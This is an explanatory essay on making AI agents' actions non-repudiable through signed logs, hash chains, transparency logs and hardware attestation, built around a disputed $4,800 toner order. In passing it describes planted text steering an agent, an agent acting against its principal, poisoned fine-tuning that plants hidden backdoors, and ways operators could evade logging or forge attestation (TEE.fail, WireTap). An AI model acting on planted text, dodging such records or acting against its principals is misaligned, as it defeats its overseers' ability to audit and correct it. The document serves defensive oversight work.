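The parties can give the signing key to somebody with no stake in the dispute, so that the supplier doesn't have to rely on the company's own records. Keita and Homan (2026) propose this for scientific publishing in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. They want conferences to require a signed record of each experiment, made with a key that the researchers never hold. Without such a record, reviewers can't tell whether a paper's figures came from a real experiment, because researchers control their own logs and can edit them or choose which to share. Keita and Homan built a system called K-Veritas to produce these records, then extended it to the actions of AI agents.

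### How K-Veritas records a computation

1. The researcher adds "kveritas run" in front of the command that starts the experiment. The experiment's own code stays the same.

2. A program called the observer runs alongside it on the researcher's machine. It saves everything the experiment prints, picks out the reported figures, hashes the source files before and after, and repeatedly measures processor, memory and graphics card use.

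3. When the experiment ends, the observer computes a single SHA-256 hash of the whole record. It sends only this hash, 64 characters long, to an outside service.

4. The service signs the hash and returns the signature, which seals the record.

5. The observer puts the record and signature in a PDF report that anyone can check with the service's public key.

One published record covers the training of a small language model with 15 million parameters. The run took 2 hours and 23 minutes, used up to 99% of the graphics card's capacity, and reached an error score of 1.1907. If the researcher changed that score in the report, the signature would no longer match. Another record covers a 1.8-second evaluation. The observer took only eight hardware readings, too few, according to the report, to judge whether they reflect a single real computation.

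Like Merkle's witness, the service can't examine what it signs, because it receives only a hash. It can confirm that somebody submitted the hash, but whether the record is true depends on the observer, which runs on the machine of the person being checked.

### The definition of agent non-repudiation

For agents, Keita and Homan start with a rule, D, that determines which actions need an entry in the log. It might select tool calls, file changes or messages. Their other symbols describe one such action and its entry:

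| Symbol | Meaning | In the toner example |
|---|---|---|
| D | The rule for which actions to log | Log every message to an outside website |
| xₖ | An action that D selects | Sending the toner order |
| L | The log of the session | Everything logged while restocking the office |
| eₖ | The entry for xₖ | The line about the toner order |
| αₖ | The agent that acted | The purchasing agent |
| (ιₖ, ωₖ) | The inputs and outputs observed at the time | The order details and any result |
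| V | The verifier | The supplier's checking software |

Each entry must also record the action's position in the session, for example after the agent opened a price list. A system provides agent non-repudiation if, after the session ends, nobody can deny or alter the agent's identity, the content or the position without V rejecting the log and locating the altered entry. "Nobody" includes the agent and its operator. If a planning agent starts a purchasing agent, the log names both, so the operator can't later attribute the order to the planner.

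The log must also be complete. K-Veritas places a recording hook between the agent and its tools, and the hook writes each entry before letting the action proceed. If the agent logged its own actions, a bug or a dishonest operator could skip an entry. The hook guarantees a complete log only if every selected action passes through it. If the agent can start a program with its own internet connection, the hook may record that the program started but not what it sent.

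An entry written before the order goes out can't include the supplier's reply. The definition requires outputs as well as inputs, so the reply presumably needs a separate entry.

The definition doesn't require that anyone wanted the action, so a perfect log could contain an order caused by planted text. But if D also covers the pages the agent reads, the log can help show that this happened.

Keita and Homan report no trials of the agent recorder. The 43 records in their public registry in October 2026 came from research fields such as robotics, databases and computer vision.

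### What the bound on false records assumes

Keita and Homan also give a mathematical bound for experiments. Let R be the observer's record, and let R′ and σ′ be the record and signature that somebody later presents. Then:

Pr[Verify(R′, σ′) = 1 and R′ ≠ R] ≤ εₛ + εₕ

The left side is the probability that the presented record passes the check even though it differs from the observer's. On the right, εₛ is the chance of forging a signature and εₕ is the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero. Keita and Homan conclude that a false record can pass only if someone breaks the signature scheme or the hash function.

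This is true only if "false" means different from what the observer recorded. Suppose the observer's own record, R, is wrong with probability q. A false record can pass either because it differs from R or because R itself is false, so the probability that one passes is at most εₛ + εₕ + q. If εₛ and εₕ add up to one in a billion and q is one in a hundred (invented figures), almost all of the risk comes from q, and a stronger signature scheme would not noticeably reduce it.

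Keita and Homan acknowledge that a compromised operating system, malicious firmware, or a virtual machine that misreports its hardware can give the observer false readings. They write that an observer running as an ordinary program can't prevent this, and they plan to add hardware-backed attestation.

The observer also misses anything that happens outside it. K-Veritas registers every run under the observer when the run ends, even if it fails, so a researcher can't record 20 runs and hide 19. But the researcher can still do those 19 without the observer. An operator could likewise run a second copy of an agent without the recorder, and the first copy's log would still look complete.

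Keita and Homan reply that K-Veritas makes cheating harder, because a researcher who could otherwise invent results in a text editor has to run a real computation or compromise the operating system. This is a good argument for experiments that keep a graphics card busy for hours, but it is weaker for an agent's actions, because sending an order takes very little computing and the hardware readings would hardly show whether it happened.

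### A hash chain with three entries

K-Veritas links an agent's log entries in a hash chain. At the start of a session, the service signs a statement of the rule D, the session's identity and the start time. The hash of this statement is the first link, ℓ₀. For each new entry eⱼ, the software joins the entry to the previous link and hashes the result, so ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ∥ ℓⱼ₋₁). When the session ends, the service signs the last link.

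A toy hash shows how this works. Add the amount of an order to three times the previous link, and keep the last two digits. Suppose ℓ₀ is 17 and the agent orders $25 of paper, $4,800 of toner and $60 of pens:

- Paper: 25 + 3 × 17 = 76, so the link is 76.
- Toner: 4,800 + 3 × 76 = 5,028, so the link is 28.
- Pens: 60 + 3 × 28 = 144, so the link is 44.

The service signs 44. Anyone who later receives the log can repeat the arithmetic:

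| What the operator does | Last link | Does the check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the log alone | 44 | Nothing to reveal |
| Changes the toner order to $480 after the seal | 84 | Yes |
| Deletes the toner order after the seal | 88 | Yes |
| Swaps the toner and the pens after the seal | 64 | Yes |
| Removes the pens after the seal | 28 | Yes |
| Records the toner as $480 from the start | 84, which the service signs | No |

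In the last case, the chain preserves the false entry, and no one can tell from the log that the agent actually ordered $4,800 of toner.

The toy hash would also miss a change from $4,800 to $4,700, because the last two digits stay the same. εₕ measures this kind of collision, which is practically impossible with SHA-256.

The service's signature protects the log only after the session ends. Until then, an operator who controls the machine could change an entry and recalculate every later link. If an agent runs for weeks, the operator has a long time to tamper. The operator could shorten this period by ending sessions more often or sending intermediate links to the service.

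### Transparency logs and SCITT

A dishonest signing service could help an operator by sealing a second version of a session. A transparency log, an append-only list that anyone with access can check, makes this harder to hide. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes registering agents' records in such logs. The log issues a receipt for every record, after which nobody can credibly deny that the record existed with that content when the log registered it. The draft recommends registering records with several logs and checking that they agree, to protect against a dishonest one.

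Kühlewind and Birkholz would use SCITT, the IETF's design for registering signed statements. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June, describes it. SCITT was designed for supply chains, so a software company might sign a statement about what a release contains and submit it to a transparency service. If the statement meets the service's policy, the service registers it and returns a receipt. Kühlewind and Birkholz want a version for audit records, with rules on which agents and recorders may register them.

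In the toner example, a receipt for the link 44 would expose a later attempt to present 84, even if the signing service had agreed to sign both. If the log was false from the start, the receipt would be for 84, but the operator would still have had to commit to that version before knowing what the dispute would be about. For example, a company that regrets a March order in June can't remove it from the March log.

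### The supplier's matching record

Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent can't provide non-repudiation to others just by recording itself. They want the user, the agent and the outside service to each keep records, linked by shared identifiers. The outside service would record the request it received rather than the agent's description of it.

If the company's sealed log and the supplier's records both show a $4,800 order, the company can't easily claim that the supplier invented it. The match is strong evidence because the company and the supplier have opposite interests. If the company's log shows $480 instead, at least one record is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. If the log shows no order, perhaps a thief placed it, an unrecorded copy of the agent did, or the supplier made it up.

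Comparing records can also show where an instruction went wrong. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If the user's and first agent's records both specify a cheap fare, but the booking agency's request to the airline specifies business class, the booking agency is probably at fault. The order's signature alone would not show this, because all three agents might have signed their messages correctly.

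Whether anyone can require such records depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. It can require complete logs, but it may also control all of those logs. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. Those rules could require each participant to sign its own segment of a shared log, so that no participant could rewrite another's. A participant could still put false entries in its own segment, and only another participant in the same exchange could contradict them. The third setting is the open internet, where no central authority can make a stranger's agent keep a log.

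### The IETF's AUDIT session

In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* asked the IETF for a meeting about forming a working group on these records. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but an AUDIT session was on the programme of its November meeting in San Francisco.

The IETF's agenda set aside 90 minutes for the session. Kühlewind was to present the architecture, including privacy and the difference between logging and auditing. Three shorter talks were to cover individual users, companies that set up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter. The agenda ruled out presentations of specific technical solutions, so the session was about whether and how to begin the work. The architecture is still a draft by two individuals, with no formal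 standing at the IETF.

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reflected on the same November meeting. Flanagan thinks the best reason to identify agents may be to work out who is liable when something goes wrong, but worries that the same information would let companies track people.

### Privacy, dependence and collusion

Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find an affordable flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A full audit trail could reveal all of this. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that shared identifiers let companies connect a person's activity across services. They suggest encrypting the identifiers so that only an auditor can read them, or using a different identifier for each service. They would also register only hashes of conversations,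 although registering a hash still reveals that something happened and when.

K-Veritas already sends only hashes to its service. This protects the company's data, but the log stays with the company. If the company deletes the log, the signed link shows that it existed but not what it contained. A contract could require the company to keep the log or give an encrypted copy to a third party.

Everyone who relies on the service depends on its security. Keita and Homan acknowledge that anyone who stole its key could produce valid records of anything. They recommend regular key replacement, outside audits, and eventually several independent services. They also take seriously the objection that a single service could have too much power over which results count as legitimate, and propose that conferences treat its records as advice.

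In K-Veritas, only the service signs the agent's log, the arrangement Merkle rejected. If the agent's runtime also signed each entry, the service could not forge a log alone. This would be closer to the countersignature Merkle preferred.

Separate parties can also collude. An outside operator that earns a commission might agree with the supplier to invent an order, and their records would match. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture doesn't protect against collusion across all the roles or against a service that refuses to record what happened. To protect itself from its operator, a company needs at least one record from a party that neither the operator nor the supplier controls.

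### Answers for a key an independent witness holds

The service and any staff with access to its signing system can use the key. The operator can use it indirectly by submitting hashes through the observer. An intruder who takes over the operator's machine can do the same, but malware on that machine can't copy the key.

The signature covers the whole session through its last link, including the order of the actions and which agent took each one. It covers the pages the agent read only if rule D selects them.

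The service, or anyone who steals its key, could produce a false record. The operator could also produce one by deceiving the observer or by rewriting the log before the session ends. Once the session ends, the operator would need the service's help to produce a false record, and a transparency log could expose the second version.

The company can still claim that planted text misled the agent, though the log may now help to test this. It can no longer claim that someone stole the key from its machines, because the key was never there. But it can claim that an intruder controlled the operating system and fed the observer a false account. To answer that, the supplier would need independent evidence of what software the machine was running.

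## PAL*M and related systems: hardware attestation of weights and scaffolding

Remote attestation can supply that evidence, because the processor signs a report of the software it has loaded. For an AI agent, the report would ideally cover both the scaffolding and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how to attest a large model's weights together with its prompts and answers. Other systems attest the agent's code, and a few attempt to attest both the code and the weights.

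### From the chip maker to the toner order

Suppose the toner agent runs in a rented data centre, on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA graphics card (GPU) for the model. A processor feature called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolates a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, from the data centre's staff and software. The supplier could trace an order back to the two chip makers through seven links:

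1. The supplier starts from Intel's public root key, which it has to take on trust. Intel's certificates lead from this key to a key for each genuine processor.

2. The processor's key certifies an attestation key. An isolated Intel program called the quoting enclave holds the attestation key and uses it to sign reports.

3. Intel's TDX software hashes the virtual machine before it starts. When a program inside asks for a report, the processor includes this hash and adds a checksum that only the processor can make. The quoting enclave verifies the checksum and signs the report.

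4. The GPU signs its own report on its firmware and settings, using a key that NVIDIA's certificates authenticate. The GPU and the virtual machine also agree on a secret key for their connection, so the data centre can't quietly substitute another card.

5. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the weights as it loads them.

6. The same software hashes the scaffolding, including the agent's code, standing instructions and tool definitions.

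7. The software creates a signing key pair and puts the public half in the report, in a field reserved for a program's own data. The secret half stays inside. The supplier uses the public half to check the signature on the toner order.

The hardware measures only the virtual machine and the GPU. The hashes of the weights and scaffolding come from software, which could report any value. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could load a virtual machine with a backdoor that misreports the model. The supplier would catch this at the third link, because the altered virtual machine has a different hash.

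The seventh link is the easiest to build. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes an experiment in which a program created an Ethereum key inside its protected environment. The public half of that key became the only identity the program needed to act on a public blockchain.

### The hashes a verifier needs in advance

A genuine report full of unfamiliar hashes tells the supplier almost nothing. It needs a list of acceptable values from people in a position to know them:

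| What the report measures | Who can supply the expected value |
|---|---|
| Processor firmware and settings | Intel |
| GPU firmware and driver | NVIDIA, which publishes approved measurements |
| Virtual machine | Whoever built it, or anyone who can rebuild it exactly from public source code |
| Weights | The model's developer, or anyone with a trusted copy of an open model |
| Scaffolding | The operator, or an auditor who has inspected it |

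The report also has to include a fresh challenge. Otherwise the operator could present a report from last month, before it changed the software.

Operators may not want to publish their code and prompts. If they don't, attestation alone proves only that something ran correctly, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). An auditor could inspect the code in private and attach the findings to its hash, so that the supplier can match the attestation report to the audit without seeing the code. The supplier then has to trust the auditor, and the operator needs a new audit after every prompt edit, because any edit changes the hash.

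A small supplier would probably have another company check the reports and rely on its answer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* criticises Microsoft's Azure Attestation as a "proprietary black box" whose signature customers must take on trust. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the check itself visible. The machine under examination identifies a checking program, and the verifier runs it in a sandbox. The signed result includes the program's hash, so the supplier can reject a result from a program it doesn't recognise.

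### What PAL*M attests

Chantasantitam and colleagues built their prototype on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. It attests how the inputs and outputs of an operation relate to each other, and it can do so without revealing a private model or dataset:

| Operation | What the report ties together |
|---|---|
| Preparing a dataset | The original and the processed data |
| Describing a dataset | The data and a statistic, such as the distribution of word lengths |
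| Training | The data, settings, model design and finished weights |
| Fine-tuning or compressing a model | The old weights, the method, any new data and the new weights |
| Testing a model | The weights, the test questions and the score |
| Answering one prompt | The prompt, the weights and the answer |
| Answering within a conversation | The same, plus the conversation so far |

For a single prompt q, the claim is that the answer r = M(T(q)), where M is the model and T is the tokenizer. The tokenizer splits text into units the model can process. The report contains separate hashes of q, r, T and M. The virtual machine hashes them as it uses them, adds the challenge and the name of the operation, and requests the signed report. Whoever asked for the report can then pass it to any number of verifiers.

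Reports can also form a chain. If one report shows that fine-tuning produced certain weights, and another shows that the same weights produced an answer, a verifier can connect the answer to the training data.

In the toner example, such a report could show that a particular model produced the text of the $4,800 order from a particular prompt, but not that the scaffolding sent the order. PAL*M does not define a property for tool calls, so an operator would have to add one.

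### Hashing data that doesn't fit in memory

Some training datasets exceed 800 GB, so the software leaves them on an ordinary disk and reads records as it needs them. The host controls that disk. If the software hashed the whole file first and read it later, the host could change records in between.

The prototype therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary hash chain would give a different result for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash instead, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together:

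MSH = ∏ h(b)^m(b)

Here h(b) is the number for record b, and m(b) is how many times the software reads it. The software keeps only the remainder after dividing the product by a large prime. With a toy prime of 101 and three records whose numbers are 5, 7 and 11, the product is 385 and the remainder is 82, regardless of the order in which the software reads the records. If the host changes the second record so that its number is 8, the remainder becomes 36. If the host supplies the first record again in place of the third, the remainder becomes 74. The real prime has 2,048 bits, which makes it practically impossible to find a different collection with the same result.

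The order of training data can affect a model, so the host might try to supply record 40 when the software asks for record 12. To prevent this, the software hashes each record together with its position.

The weights are simpler to measure. The prototype assumes that they fit in the GPU's memory and gives them an ordinary SHA-256 hash.

### The cost of measuring

The cost depends mainly on how much work follows each hash. These results are for the Llama-3.1-8B model, except that the training test used the much smaller GPT-2 and the dataset test used no model. In the first four rows the data stayed on disk:

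| Operation | Time without measurement | Time with measurement | Measurement's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
| Training | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 5.6% |
| Answering a standard test | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 11.2% |
| Describing a dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 42.5% |
| Single-prompt test | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 66.4% |
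| Conversation of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 11.4% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead as under 11% for common operations, but two of these figures are slightly higher. They also calculate the percentages from the total time, including the overhead. The single-prompt test took three times as long as it did without the overhead.

Almost all of that delay came from hashing, which took 27 seconds in the single-prompt test and 28 seconds in the whole conversation. The weights file is 15 GB, and smaller models took proportionally less time. An agent that kept its weights in protected memory could probably hash them once and then produce each new report in about a second. That would be fast enough for purchase orders but slow for an agent that signs every web request.

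The researchers modelled the protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. It confirmed that an attacker who controls the host and the network can't forge or replay a report undetected. The proof assumes that the chips work as intended. It excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing.

### EnclaveX and the administrator inside the machine

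A confidential virtual machine keeps out the data centre's owner, but someone else may still have legitimate access. Many companies manage their programs with Kubernetes, whose administrator can open a command line inside the virtual machine and read whatever it holds. The attestation report would still look normal if this happened. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) adds a second layer of attestation for the application itself.

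1. The user checks the attestation of a configuration service, which runs in its own trusted execution environment (TEE), and gives it a list of acceptable hashes.

2. The virtual machine boots. The hardware measures the firmware, which measures the operating system, including a special module in its core. The module then has the GPU attested.

3. The configuration service checks both reports and issues a signing key to the module. It also marks this virtual machine as attested, so that a second copy can't pass as the same one.

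4. The module hashes the running application and signs the hash.

5. The service compares the hash with the user's list. If it matches, the service releases the application's passwords and decryption keys.

The operating system also disables the tools that copy a program's memory, so the administrator can't extract the keys that way.

An operator could use the fifth step to deliver the toner agent's signing key. But the configuration service would then also hold the key and could sign false orders. Having the application create its own key and report only the public half would be safer. The operator would also need to decide how to attest the model's weights, because Schambach and colleagues describe a hash of the application but not a separate hash of the weights.

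Attesting the virtual machine and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and the application layer added about 0.015 seconds. Running in confidential mode slowed the system much more. Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% on an NVIDIA H200 compared with an unprotected machine, and the overhead was smallest when the GPU handled many requests together. In confidential mode, the processor and GPU have to encrypt everything they exchange, which also requires extra copying.

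The experiment didn't test the complete chain from Intel's root to a real agent. Intel's software couldn't verify reports from the pre-production machine, so the researchers skipped that check. They also skipped any GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognise. They installed the module's signing key by hand, and the application they attested did nothing and exited. The timings are still a useful guide to speed. The researchers also didn't try physical attacks, such as probing the memory, which the design is meant to withstand.

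### Measuring the scaffolding as well as the weights

Omega comes closest to covering a whole agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is built on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Omega hashes the agent's code, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model) and the developers' prompts, then combines the hashes into one attested identity. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, ranks Omega among the more complete designs and notes that its agents can check each other's identities before working together.

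Omega runs many agents in one virtual machine, because each virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to start. The agents run at the lowest privilege level, and a more privileged program checks their actions against a policy and records them in a log that the agents can't alter. For the toner supplier, this design would combine the runtime's role in the Agent Authenticator with evidence that nobody had replaced the runtime.

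*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also compares the model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, but only in a simulation. Its checks produce no signed report, so an outside supplier couldn't use them.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) ties weights to a key without special hardware. A fixed formula computes the weights from the agent's secret key, and a mathematical proof lets a public blockchain confirm the connection without seeing the key. The network in the experiment had only 416 weights, which were effectively random. A language model's weights come from training, so an operator couldn't generate them from a key this way.

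### A social media account that no person could use

The best-known attempt to give an agent exclusive control of its credentials began on 29 October 2024. Members of Nous Research, an AI developer, and of Teleport and Flashbots, which work on cryptocurrency technology, launched an agent called TEE_HEE that posted on X every half hour. They wanted to show that no person was secretly writing its posts. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how they gave it the account:

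1. The developers entered the password of an email account into a program running inside a TDX virtual machine. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated itself.

2. The program logged in to X, changed that password as well and linked the X account to the sealed email address. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.

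3. The program obtained a token for posting, which it kept inside the virtual machine.

Immediately after changing the passwords, the program requested an attestation report containing the account's name. Anyone who had read the public code could see that the program would produce this report only after taking over the account.

The attestation report covered the scaffolding but not the weights. The model ran elsewhere, and the agent reached it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models. The developers acknowledged relying on OpenRouter to return the model's real answers. Someone at OpenRouter could have dictated a post by replacing an answer. X could also have created a post, because it runs the site and issues the token. Nous Research suggests a stronger arrangement in which the agent signs each post with a sealed private key and readers ignore posts without a valid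 signature.

Phala, whose software hosted the agent, describes in *truth of AI Agent* comparing the attestation report with the operating system and the program. Outsiders couldn't yet rebuild the operating system image exactly from its source. The developers couldn't publish the startup file because it contained passwords, so Phala used a zero-knowledge proof to show that the hidden file had the reported hash and named the right program. The proof didn't cover the file's other settings, which might have affected how the program behaved.

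About 90 minutes after the agent appeared, somebody created a cryptocurrency called TEE. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* reported that its value passed 40 million within six hours; Phala's figure is $45 million. Phala says that neither the agent nor its developers created the coin, and that the attestation makes this easy to verify. The attestation can support only the claim about the agent, because it covers one machine and doesn't show what the developers did on their other computers.

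The arrangement was also temporary, because the program was due to reveal the account's credentials to an administrator after seven days so that people could recover it. From 5 November, a post could have come from a person, although the signature on the original report would still be valid. Anyone who read the code carefully would have known about the deadline. Marlin's *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* describes a similar service that takes sole control of an X account and locks out its original user.

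### What matching hashes leave open

Suppose every hash behind the toner order matches, and the hardware is sound. If the design also rules out a copied key and a record forged by the operator, the earlier invented figures change as follows:

| Explanation | After checking the signature | After checking the attestation too |
|---|---|---|
| The company wanted the order | 60% | 75% |
| Planted text misled the agent | 16% | 20% |
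| The agent acted against its principal | 4% | 5% |
| A thief used a copied key | 10% | 0% |
| The operator made the record | 10% | 0% |

Planted text on a web page doesn't change the weights or the code, so the attestation report contains the same hashes whether the order was wanted or the agent was misled. The odds between the two are therefore still 60 to 16. Web pages, memory and tool results usually arrive after the measurement. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a trusted execution environment (TEE) will run whatever code it receives, without checking whether the agent's intent was legitimate.

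The table also understates what the operator can still do. An operator who wants a commission can no longer sign an invented order directly, but can still tell the genuine agent to buy toner.

Even the agent's code may change after the report. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that an attested agent can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. A supplier that checks Monday's report can't tell which tools the agent had on Thursday, unless the measured software blocks new tools or triggers a new report when one is added.

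The approved weights may be faulty. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor in small models when clean, contrasting data is added. If a developer unknowingly published such a model, its hash would still match. Bodea and colleagues acknowledge that models may contain flaws, but assume that a component behaves as expected once Omega has validated it. If a dataset is later found to be poisoned, attested training records could still identify every model that used it.

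### Hashing the inputs and outputs

Much of this gap exists because designers choose not to measure what the agent reads. The software could hash every prompt, web page and answer and include the hashes in its reports, as Chantasantitam and colleagues do for conversations. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that when a public program does this, a verifier knows which program ran, what went in and what came out. Omega likewise links each output in its log to the input, the context and the policy in force.

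Such records would help with the toner dispute. If the log contained a page with planted instructions, that would strongly suggest the agent was misled, as before, but the operator would find an attested log much harder to fake. If the log is complete and contains no such page, the odds that the company wanted the order rise from 60:16 to about 37:1, using the same invented percentages.

If someone keeps the pages as well as their hashes, an investigator with the exact weights could also run the model again. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes replaying recorded inputs to check that the declared model produced an output. An investigator could also replay them without the suspicious page. If the model orders toner in most runs with the page and in almost none without it, the page very probably caused the order.

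Hashing an input doesn't prove that it is genuine. The operator may be able to supply a fake web page, which the software would hash just as it would a real one. Supplying a fake page is harder if the measured software makes its own encrypted connection to the website.

The operator might also repeat a request until the model gives the desired answer, and then show only the report for that run. If an ambiguous instruction leads to a toner order in 5% of runs (an invented figure), 20 runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one order. Every hash in the chosen report would be correct. To reveal the other runs, the software would have to number them and prevent the operator from deleting any or starting again with a fresh copy.

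### Answers for a key created inside attested hardware

These answers assume that the hardware works as intended. However, researchers with physical access have forged attestations in the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, and researchers have also extracted the root key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors through software.

The measured software can use the key, and the agent can use it by asking that software for a signature. The operator can use it indirectly by instructing the agent, and outsiders can do so by planting text for the agent to read. The operator and the data centre's staff can't copy the key, provided that the approved software gives them no access.

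The signature covers the order. The attestation report connects the key to the virtual machine, and to the weights and scaffolding if the software measures them. The report covers the pages the agent read only if the designers include them. A challenge shows that the report was made after the challenge was issued, but a supplier still needs an independent time stamp to prove the date to others.

Anyone who holds the chip maker's secret keys could produce a false record. So could a developer who hides a fault in software that everyone approves, or a company that supplies false expected hashes. The operator could produce a misleading record by giving the genuine agent false inputs.

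The company can no longer plausibly say that somebody copied the key or swapped the model, but it can still say that planted text misled the agent, that the approved model had a hidden flaw, or that an outside operator gave the agent an instruction the company never approved.

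## WireTap and TEE.fail: attestation forged with physical access

Attestation is useful in a dispute only if the machine's owner cannot extract the processor's secrets. In autumn 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extracted the keys behind Intel's attestation reports from the server processors they tested. The attacks required physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. With such a key, the researchers could produce a valid report for software that had never run in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

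### What the attacks required

In both attacks, the researchers placed a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. WireTap targeted Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which isolate a single program. TEE.fail also targeted Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, and SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
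|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Affected systems | SGX on 3rd generation Intel Xeon | SGX and TDX on 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6; SEV-SNP on AMD Zen 5 |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Reported time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Keys extracted | An SGX attestation key | The Intel key that certifies attestation keys; on AMD, a program's own signing keys |

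The Intel generations are those listed in Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a June 2026 review whose author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, a 2026 poster, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call that figure vastly overestimated. They used secondhand parts and basic tools, and think a computer hobbyist could do the same.

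The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system. Someone who broke into a data centre would struggle to get both that control and physical access, but an operator that owns its servers already has both.

### Why encrypting the memory didn't protect the keys

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, and a TEE encrypts the data before sending it to them. The affected processors use deterministic encryption, so the same value stored at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

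Simple codes have the same weakness. Suppose a company's telegrams always replace "accept" with KXQ and "refuse" with BWM. A clerk at the telegraph office can't read the first telegram, but can read later ones after seeing how the company behaves. Someone who watches memory traffic can similarly recognise repeated values and learn from them without breaking the encryption.

The older version of SGX for personal computers avoided this by varying the ciphertext on every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection on servers to increase the encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Language models need the extra space. For example, the 15 GB weights file in the PAL\*M tests would not have fitted in the older design.

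In a technical paper published shortly after the attacks, Intel (2025) rated its memory protection as follows:

| Protection | Against software | Against physical attack | Against physical attack, with memory checksums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data put back in place | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" secrecy means the encryption protects against someone who sees the ciphertext only once. Programmers can reduce the risk by mixing random values into sensitive data each time they store it, though this takes more memory. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

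### What one extracted key can certify

A supplier could trace an attested toner order back to the chip makers through seven links. TEE.fail breaks this chain by extracting the processor's own key, which certifies attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues used the extracted key to certify attestation keys they had made outside any TEE, which let them sign any report they liked. The supplier's check would still succeed because Intel's certificates still lead to the processor's key.

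| Link | What the supplier believes | What the forger can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's certificates | A genuine processor | Genuine certificates |
| Attestation key | An isolated Intel program holds it | A key the forger made |
| Virtual machine | It has the approved hash | The approved hash, copied into the report |
| GPU report | It describes the card that ran the model | A genuine report from another computer |
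| Weights | They have the approved hash | The approved hash, with any model or none |
| Scaffolding | It has the approved hash | The approved hash, with any code or none |
| Signing key for orders | Its secret half stays inside the virtual machine | A key the forger can use freely |

TEE.fail describes a test in which a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements passed at "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. This level means that the processor has the current security updates, but no update fixes this problem. A supplier that compared the measurements with its own list of approved hashes would have rejected that report, but a real forger would copy the approved hashes, which are not secret. The supplier's fresh challenge doesn't help either, because the forger can include it in the report.

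An extracted key also works on any computer and can sign any number of reports. An operator probably wouldn't buy the equipment and take a server apart to fake one $4,800 toner order, but it might if it handled thousands of orders, because it would only need to extract the key once.

### BuilderNet and stolen secrets

Chuang and colleagues tested what a forger could do to real systems. One was BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars each month. It uses TDX so that its users don't have to trust the people running the servers. The researchers showed that a malicious server operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without being detected. According to the June review, they worked on a test instance, not the live service.

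Many systems, like BuilderNet, release secrets to any machine that passes attestation. If an operator used EnclaveX to deliver an agent's signing key, someone who forged an attestation could obtain the key and sign orders that no agent had produced.

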